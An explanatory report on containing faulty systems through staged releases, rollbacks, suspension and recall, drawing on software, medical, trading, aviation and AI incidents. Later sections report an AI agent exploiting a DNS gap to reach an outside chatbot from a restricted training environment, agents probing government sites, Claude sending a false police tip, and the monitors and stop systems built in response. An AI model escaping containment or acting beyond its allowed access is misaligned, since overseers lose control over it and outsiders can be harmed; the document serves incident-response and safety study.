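When attackers are already exploiting a weakness, releasing the fix in stages leaves everyone outside the first group unprotected while they wait. Whether the wait is worthwhile depends on how long it lasts and how likely the fix is to cause damage.

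Suppose a million computers need a fix, and attackers break into 0.1% of the unprotected ones each day. The fix has a 1 in 200 chance of containing a fault that crashes every computer that installs it. If the company releases the fix to every computer at once, the expected number of crashes is 5,000. If it starts with 1% of computers and stops if they crash, the expected number is 50.

| Length of the first stage | Expected crashes prevented | Extra break-ins |
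|---|---|---|
| One hour | 4,950 | 41 |
| One day | 4,950 | 990 |
| One week | 4,950 | 6,930 |

A one-hour stage is worthwhile if a break-in is less than 120 times as bad as a crash, and a one-day stage only if it is less than five times as bad. An hour is enough here because a crash is obvious at once. A fix that slowly corrupts data would need a longer stage, and the company might have to accept the risk of missing the corruption.

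CrowdStrike and Cloudflare had built their fast systems to keep up with attackers. But CrowdStrike's July 2024 update was a routine one to collect information about possible new attack methods, and delaying it by an hour would have done little harm. Cloudflare's refresh of its bot file was also routine.

Cloudflare's outage on 5 December 2025 came closer to a real conflict. The company was protecting customers from a serious weakness in React, a widely used tool for building websites. Cloudflare (2025) explains that engineers were releasing the main protective change in stages when they noticed an internal testing tool didn't support it. They switched the tool off through a system that updates the whole network within seconds. This triggered a years-old bug, and websites accounting for 28% of Cloudflare's traffic failed for about 25 minutes.

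Engineers released the urgent change in stages, but the less important change, switching off a testing tool, caused the outage. Customers didn't need the tool, so engineers could have switched it off gradually too. Cloudflare later concluded that near-instant changes to its whole network are useful in many cases but "rarely necessary".

A company can also make a fix less urgent by putting other defences around the weakness. Cloudflare argued in 2026 that these defences matter more than how quickly the fix arrives. For instance, if a firewall already blocks the known attacks, the company can take a day to check the fix before releasing it.

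### Staging at AI companies

In 2026, OpenAI promised to work on catching bad configurations before they reach all users, and Anthropic promised that more of its staff would use the public version of Claude Code. This should make Anthropic's staff a better first group to receive changes.

These promises address different problems. A bad routing configuration causes errors that software can count, so OpenAI could use much the same method as Cloudflare. Claude Code's faults made its work worse without stopping it, and an automatic system can't reverse a release for poor quality unless it can measure quality.

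A small stage would be enough to catch many such faults if the company had a good way to measure them. Suppose a programming agent normally completes 80% of its tasks, and a new version completes 77%. A company that could tell whether each task had succeeded would need only about 2,000 tasks with the new version for a 95% chance of noticing the drop, again with a 5% chance of a false alarm. A popular agent could handle that many within minutes. But a user may not discover until days later that the agent's code doesn't work, and may never tell the company.

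## Stopping, reversing and recalling a faulty system

When a fault gets past a staged release, the company has to limit the harm, often before it knows the cause. It can switch off one feature, restrict access for some users or in some places, roll back to an earlier version, suspend the whole service, or recall copies that customers already have.

### From one feature to a recall

The table goes from the narrowest action to the broadest, with rough speeds.

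| Action | What it needs in advance | How fast it can work | Whom it may harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch off one feature | A separate switch for that feature | Seconds to hours | People who rely on the feature |
| Restrict users or places | Knowledge of who and where the users are | Minutes to days | The restricted group |
| Roll back | An earlier version that still works | Minutes to a day | People who need the newer version's improvements |
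| Suspend the service | A fallback that can take over | Seconds to hours | Everyone who depends on the service |
| Recall | A list of copies and the owners' cooperation | Days to years | Owners, and anyone exposed to a copy still in use |

Switching off a feature leaves the rest of the product working, but staff have to know which feature is at fault. Restrictions suit harm concentrated in one group or place, but restricting a group's access requires the company to identify who is in it. To protect children, a company has to know or guess its users' ages, and a wrong guess either misses a child or cuts off an adult. A restriction can also leave victims exposed. When X limited Grok's image editing to some paying users, those users could still make other people appear undressed in photographs.

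The speed of a rollback depends on what changed. On 9 July 2025, OpenAI quickly reversed a faulty code change that had disrupted one of its smaller models for about 20 minutes and ChatGPT's search for about 35. Rolling back the GPT-4o model took about a day. A rollback also removes any improvements in the new version, such as a security fix.

Suspending a service requires the least diagnosis but harms the most people, unless few people use it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long tasks that, during limited use by staff, failed in ways the company's tests hadn't caught. OpenAI paused access and later tested new safeguards by replaying past cases. Replaying old failures is a good way to check whether they would happen again, but it gives much less information about new ones.

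A company doesn't have to try these actions in order. If it can't tell which part is at fault, it may be safer to suspend everything and restore the parts one at a time. OpenAI did this in its research clusters after the Hugging Face incident. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it immediately paused its most capable models in any run that could execute code or use tools with possible internet access. Staff then decided for each kind of work whether it could safely resume.

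Microsoft's *Incident response readiness for AI systems* recommends starting with crude measures and refining them. In the first hour, staff block inputs known to cause harm, turn on filters and restrict access. Within 24 hours they extend the blocks to similar inputs, and over the following days or weeks they fix the source. Microsoft says a company should have at least one containment action it can carry out within 60 minutes of declaring an incident, even if it doesn't yet know the cause.

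### Therac-25: repairs based on guesses

The Therac-25 was a radiation machine for treating cancer, made by the Canadian company AECL. Between June 1985 and January 1987, it gave massive overdoses to six patients at four hospitals, and at least three died of their injuries. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reports that the first patient may have received 15,000 to 20,000 rads, when a normal treatment was about 200.

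AECL told the first hospital that the machine could not have caused the injury. After an overdose in Ontario that July, its engineers couldn't reproduce the fault but suspected a switch and redesigned that part. They then claimed the machine was at least 100,000 times safer. When a hospital in Washington state reported an injury, AECL replied that it apparently knew of no similar cases.

In March 1986 a Therac-25 radiation therapy machine injured a patient in Tyler, Texas. Its manufacturer, AECL, found nothing wrong, the hospital put the machine back into service on 7 April, and it overdosed another patient four days later. The hospital's physicist and the machine's operator then worked out how to reproduce the fault, which occurred when someone edited the treatment settings very quickly. As an interim fix, AECL told hospitals to disable the key that operators used for editing.

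The other hospitals kept using their machines. In January 1987 a different software bug caused another overdose in Washington state. In February, 20 months after the first accident, American and Canadian regulators finally told hospitals to stop routine treatment until AECL had made permanent changes. These included hardware to block an unsafe beam whatever the software did.

Until someone can reproduce a fault, any repair is a guess. Meanwhile, a hospital needs to either stop using the machine or add a safeguard that works whatever the cause. The hardware block would have protected patients from both software bugs, including the one nobody had found yet.

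AI faults can be harder to confirm than the one in AECL's Therac-25 radiation therapy machine. Once the physicist in Texas knew the right keystrokes, he could trigger that fault at will, but a chatbot may answer the same question well nine times and badly the tenth. Microsoft therefore recommends a watch period after each stage of a repair. A hosted chatbot is easier to withdraw, though, because its developer can do so everywhere itself, while AECL depended on each hospital to stop using its machine.

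### Knight Capital: a rollback that made things worse

On 1 August 2012, the American trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The US Securities and Exchange Commission explains how in its 2013 order against the firm.

Knight had been installing new code in stages over several days on eight servers that sent customers' orders to stock exchanges, but a technician missed one. The new code reused a setting that had once activated an old trading function, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. Installing the code in stages couldn't reveal the problem because no orders used the setting until the morning of 1 August. The seven updated servers then worked correctly, but the eighth ran the old function, which kept sending orders without detecting that it had already filled them.

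Staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven working servers. Orders still arrived with the setting on, so those servers began running the old function too. By the time Knight stopped the system, it had made more than 4 million trades while trying to fill 212 customer orders.

Rolling back to an earlier version is safe only if that version can handle what the rest of the system now sends it. Knight Capital would have done better to stop all outgoing orders before looking for the cause. It also had an early warning before the market opened, when an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the old function. Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

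A chatbot company usually rolls back to a version that was working for everyone days earlier, whereas Knight rolled back to code that had been idle for nine years. Rolling back an AI agent is riskier, because the older version may misread files or instructions that the newer one wrote. Knight also had a strong incentive to stop because it was losing its own money. A company running a faulty AI model may have less incentive, because the harm often falls on users or bystanders.

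### Boeing 737 MAX: waiting for a reason to ground the planes

On 29 October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX operated by Lion Air crashed in Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had caused software called MCAS to push the plane's nose down repeatedly. Boeing had not described MCAS in the pilots' manuals.

The FAA, which certifies American aircraft, issued an emergency directive on 7 November telling pilots how to respond if the nose kept moving down. In December, an internal FAA analysis estimated that without a fix there would be about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. The agency let the planes keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020) in *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*. Because the estimate covered decades of flying by a growing fleet, waiting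 months for the fix may have looked fairly safe.

An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people. China and Indonesia grounded the model the next day and the EU the day after. The FAA said on 12 March that it had "no basis to order grounding the aircraft", but it grounded the model on 13 March, citing satellite data and evidence from the crash site that suggested a link to an earlier 737 MAX crash. American airlines couldn't carry passengers on the planes until the FAA lifted its order in November 2020.

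For 132 days, the main protection against the fault was a fallback to the pilots, which failed. The Ethiopian crew cut power to the motor moving the tail, as the directive advised, but still couldn't regain control. A warning to the people who must take over should count as containment only if tests show that they can follow it under realistic pressure.

The FAA wanted evidence of a shared cause before it would ground the planes, while the Chinese regulator treated two similar crashes of a new model as enough. China's approach was better here, because the risk of killing everyone on board a faulty plane outweighs the cost of grounding a safe one.

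The argument for grounding a faulty aircraft is weaker for many AI systems. A grounded plane can't crash, and airlines can often use other aircraft, whereas switching off an AI service may itself hurt people. Regulators also hear about every airliner crash and usually recover the flight recorders, but a chatbot could contribute to 157 deaths in different towns without anyone connecting them.

### When stopping does harm

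A safe state is the condition a system should enter when it fails, to do the least harm. A plane at the gate can stay there, but a plane in the air can't just stop.

The safe state for a robotaxi depends on its surroundings. Stopping in the road can block an ambulance, but pulling over can injure someone trapped under the car. In San Francisco in October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to change the software so that they would stay stopped after such a collision.

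Stopping partway through a task can also cause problems for AI agents. An agent that stops while moving a company's records to a new database may leave some records in the old database and some in the new one. Engineers can reduce this risk by dividing the task into small steps that the software either completes or undoes.

Dependence on a service makes it more harmful to suspend. In an invented example, hospitals use an AI that normally misses 5% of tumours, but misses 15% after a faulty update. Radiologists working alone miss 10%, so suspending the AI would reduce the number of missed tumours. But if the hospitals have cut staff since adopting the AI, the remaining radiologists are overworked and miss 20%, so suspending it would be worse than leaving the faulty version running.

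| Response | Tumours missed a month, before staff cuts | Tumours missed a month, after staff cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the faulty version | 150 | 150 |
| Suspend the AI | 100 | 200 |
| Roll back | 50 | 50 |

Suspending the AI reduces the number of people with a missed tumour by 50 a month before the staff cuts but increases it by 50 a month afterwards, although the fault is the same. Rolling back to the earlier version is better in both cases, provided that version still works. A hospital could keep suspension available by retaining enough radiologists and having them regularly read some scans without the AI, but this would use up part of the savings that made the AI attractive.

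Some users depend on a model emotionally, like those who grieved when OpenAI retired GPT-4o. Other users may move to a competing service when theirs goes down, which could overload the competitor.

### OpenAI's pauses

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run remained on hold. OpenAI says making its research systems more secure involved "great cost and delays".

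These pauses show that a leading company can suspend its own research. Customers could keep using the models already released, so the pauses didn't test whether the company could suspend a service used by hundreds of millions of people.

OpenAI also set a rule that its monitors should in future warn staff within 30 minutes of finding worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and if they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. The burden of proof is therefore on those who want to continue, as it was when China grounded the 737 MAX. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power the work uses. It relies partly on the models' written reasoning, which is not always an accurate guide to their goals, as Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) points out.

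On 20 September, an agent in a restricted training environment found a gap in the system that translates internet names into addresses and used it to send a question to an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for about two and a half hours until someone stopped it manually. If the August rule applied to this alert, staff should have paused the run about two hours sooner.

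OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added two independent layers of blocking, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), which summarises OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. That article dates the pause from 20 September, while *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) places the decision on 25 September, when OpenAI also disclosed other incidents and said it expected to have to "hit pause" again as AI develops.

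### Stopping a model within 35 seconds

In November, OpenAI described a central system for stopping research jobs. OpenAI's *Control Room* says the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室* (2026), staff or a monitor mark a job as stopped, and the next time the job requests output from the model, the software checks its permission and refuses. This can take up to 35 seconds because the software temporarily stores earlier permissions, a delay OpenAI is trying to eliminate.

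The check happens where the model runs, so it works even if a researcher hasn't written a stop function. If Control Room breaks down, the software refuses every request it covers. That is a sensible safe state for research, where a false stop wastes time and money, but it would be dangerous in software that directs ambulances. Control Room covers all research on OpenAI's most capable models, while the services that customers use have separate arrangements.

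The 35 seconds is OpenAI's own figure, and it excludes the time needed to detect a problem and decide what to do. If detection took 15 minutes, as it did in September, the decision took the full 30 minutes allowed and the halt took 35 seconds, a run would end after about 46 minutes, compared with nearly three hours in September. All but 35 seconds of the 46 minutes would go to detection and the decision, so further improvement has to come mostly from making those faster. Cutting off a model's output also doesn't stop a program that an agent has already started on someone else's computer.

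On 28 September, OpenAI published guidelines for future training runs. Under these guidelines, a run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a priority alert in time, and each senior reviewer could veto training, 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice. They are meant to lead towards safety cases, which OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls an "aspirational north star". A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a risk is acceptable.

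The automatic pause wouldn't have helped on 20 September, because a person acknowledged the alert within three minutes. A stronger rule would pause the run unless someone also made a decision in time.

### Anthropic's narrower halt

In August, Anthropic argued that its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). In October, Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, and it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. One of those actions, the false tip to the Philadelphia police, had happened a month before the August statement.

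Anthropic's halt was closer to switching off a feature than to suspending a service, since the evaluations could continue offline. The halt blocks the route by which Claude reached those websites during tests, but offline tests may reveal less about how Claude behaves on the live internet, where customers will use it.

### Japan's guidance on seeing and controlling faults

The Japan AI Safety Institute's *AI-IRS Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026) uses two measures of how well an organisation can handle an incident, observability and controllability. Observability is how far staff can follow an AI system's internal state, its data and the basis for its decisions while it runs. Controllability is how far they can limit the effects of its behaviour.

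| | Staff can control the system | Staff can't control the system |
|---|---|---|
| **Staff can see what is wrong** | Ideal | "Limited control" |
| **Staff can't see what is wrong** | "Limited observation" | "Unmanaged" |

Staff knew about the problem in OpenAI's incident of 20 September, but they briefly had limited control because the automatic stop didn't work. Anthropic's routing fault in 2025 was closer to a case of limited observation, because engineers could change the service but took weeks to find what was wrong.

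The Japan AI Safety Institute's *AI-IRS Approach Book for AI Incident Response (Summary Edition)* (2026) warns that organisations that can't see the cause of a fault may shut down far more than they need to. It recommends isolating only the faulty component where possible. For example, if someone has tampered with the documents a chatbot looks up before it answers, the company could switch off the lookup and let the chatbot answer without it. It could also go back to an earlier model or remove bad training data.

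The institute says its framework is not a list of best practices, and it illustrates the benefits with invented scenarios. In one, a tampered document makes a call centre's chatbot tell customers that all returns are free. The company would have to suspend the service without the framework, but with it can switch to a clean set of documents and keep the service running. The scenario explains the idea well but is not evidence that it works. It also relies on a second AI to find the cause, and tests of AI judges suggest that a second model may make the same mistakes as the first.

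Isolating one component requires knowing which one is faulty. AECL thought it knew in 1985, and redesigned the wrong part.

### What a company can't take back

A company can't recall a model's weights once other people have downloaded them. In early 2023, Meta gave approved researchers access to the weights of its LLaMA models, and within about two weeks someone had leaked them online. Meta could ask websites to remove the files but couldn't delete them from people's computers. If a company releases weights openly and later finds a fault, it can publish a better version, but each owner decides whether to install it, and the fault remains in any copy that isn't replaced.

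Unlike users of a hosted chatbot, people who download a model can keep a version that works. A developer could reduce the risk by hosting a model for some months before releasing its weights, while it can still roll the model back. Slow or rare faults might still appear only after the release.

Outputs also outlast the model that produced them. When Anthropic fixed Claude Code in April 2026, any bad code that the faulty versions had written stayed in customers' programs. A company could warn affected users if it had recorded which version produced each answer, but keeping such records for long may conflict with users' privacy. The company can't warn people affected by output that someone else generated, such as readers of a false article or women whose altered photographs have circulated.

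Actions differ in how fully they can be undone. Staff can restore a deleted file from a backup. A bank can refund a mistaken payment, though the customer may already have missed the rent. Once a stranger has read a leaked medical record, nobody can undo the disclosure. Stock exchanges have rules for cancelling erroneous trades, but they cancelled Knight Capital's trades in only six of the 154 stocks involved.

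One remedy is to delay actions that would be hard to undo. Suppose an agent starts making wrong payments and each one waits an hour before it leaves the bank. If the company detects the fault and stops the agent within 46 minutes, it can cancel every wrong payment. If it takes as long as OpenAI did on 20 September, the payments from roughly the first hour and three-quarters will already have left the bank. To catch every wrong action, the delay has to be longer than the company takes to detect the fault and stop the agent, so it is unsuitable for urgent actions such as sending an ambulance.
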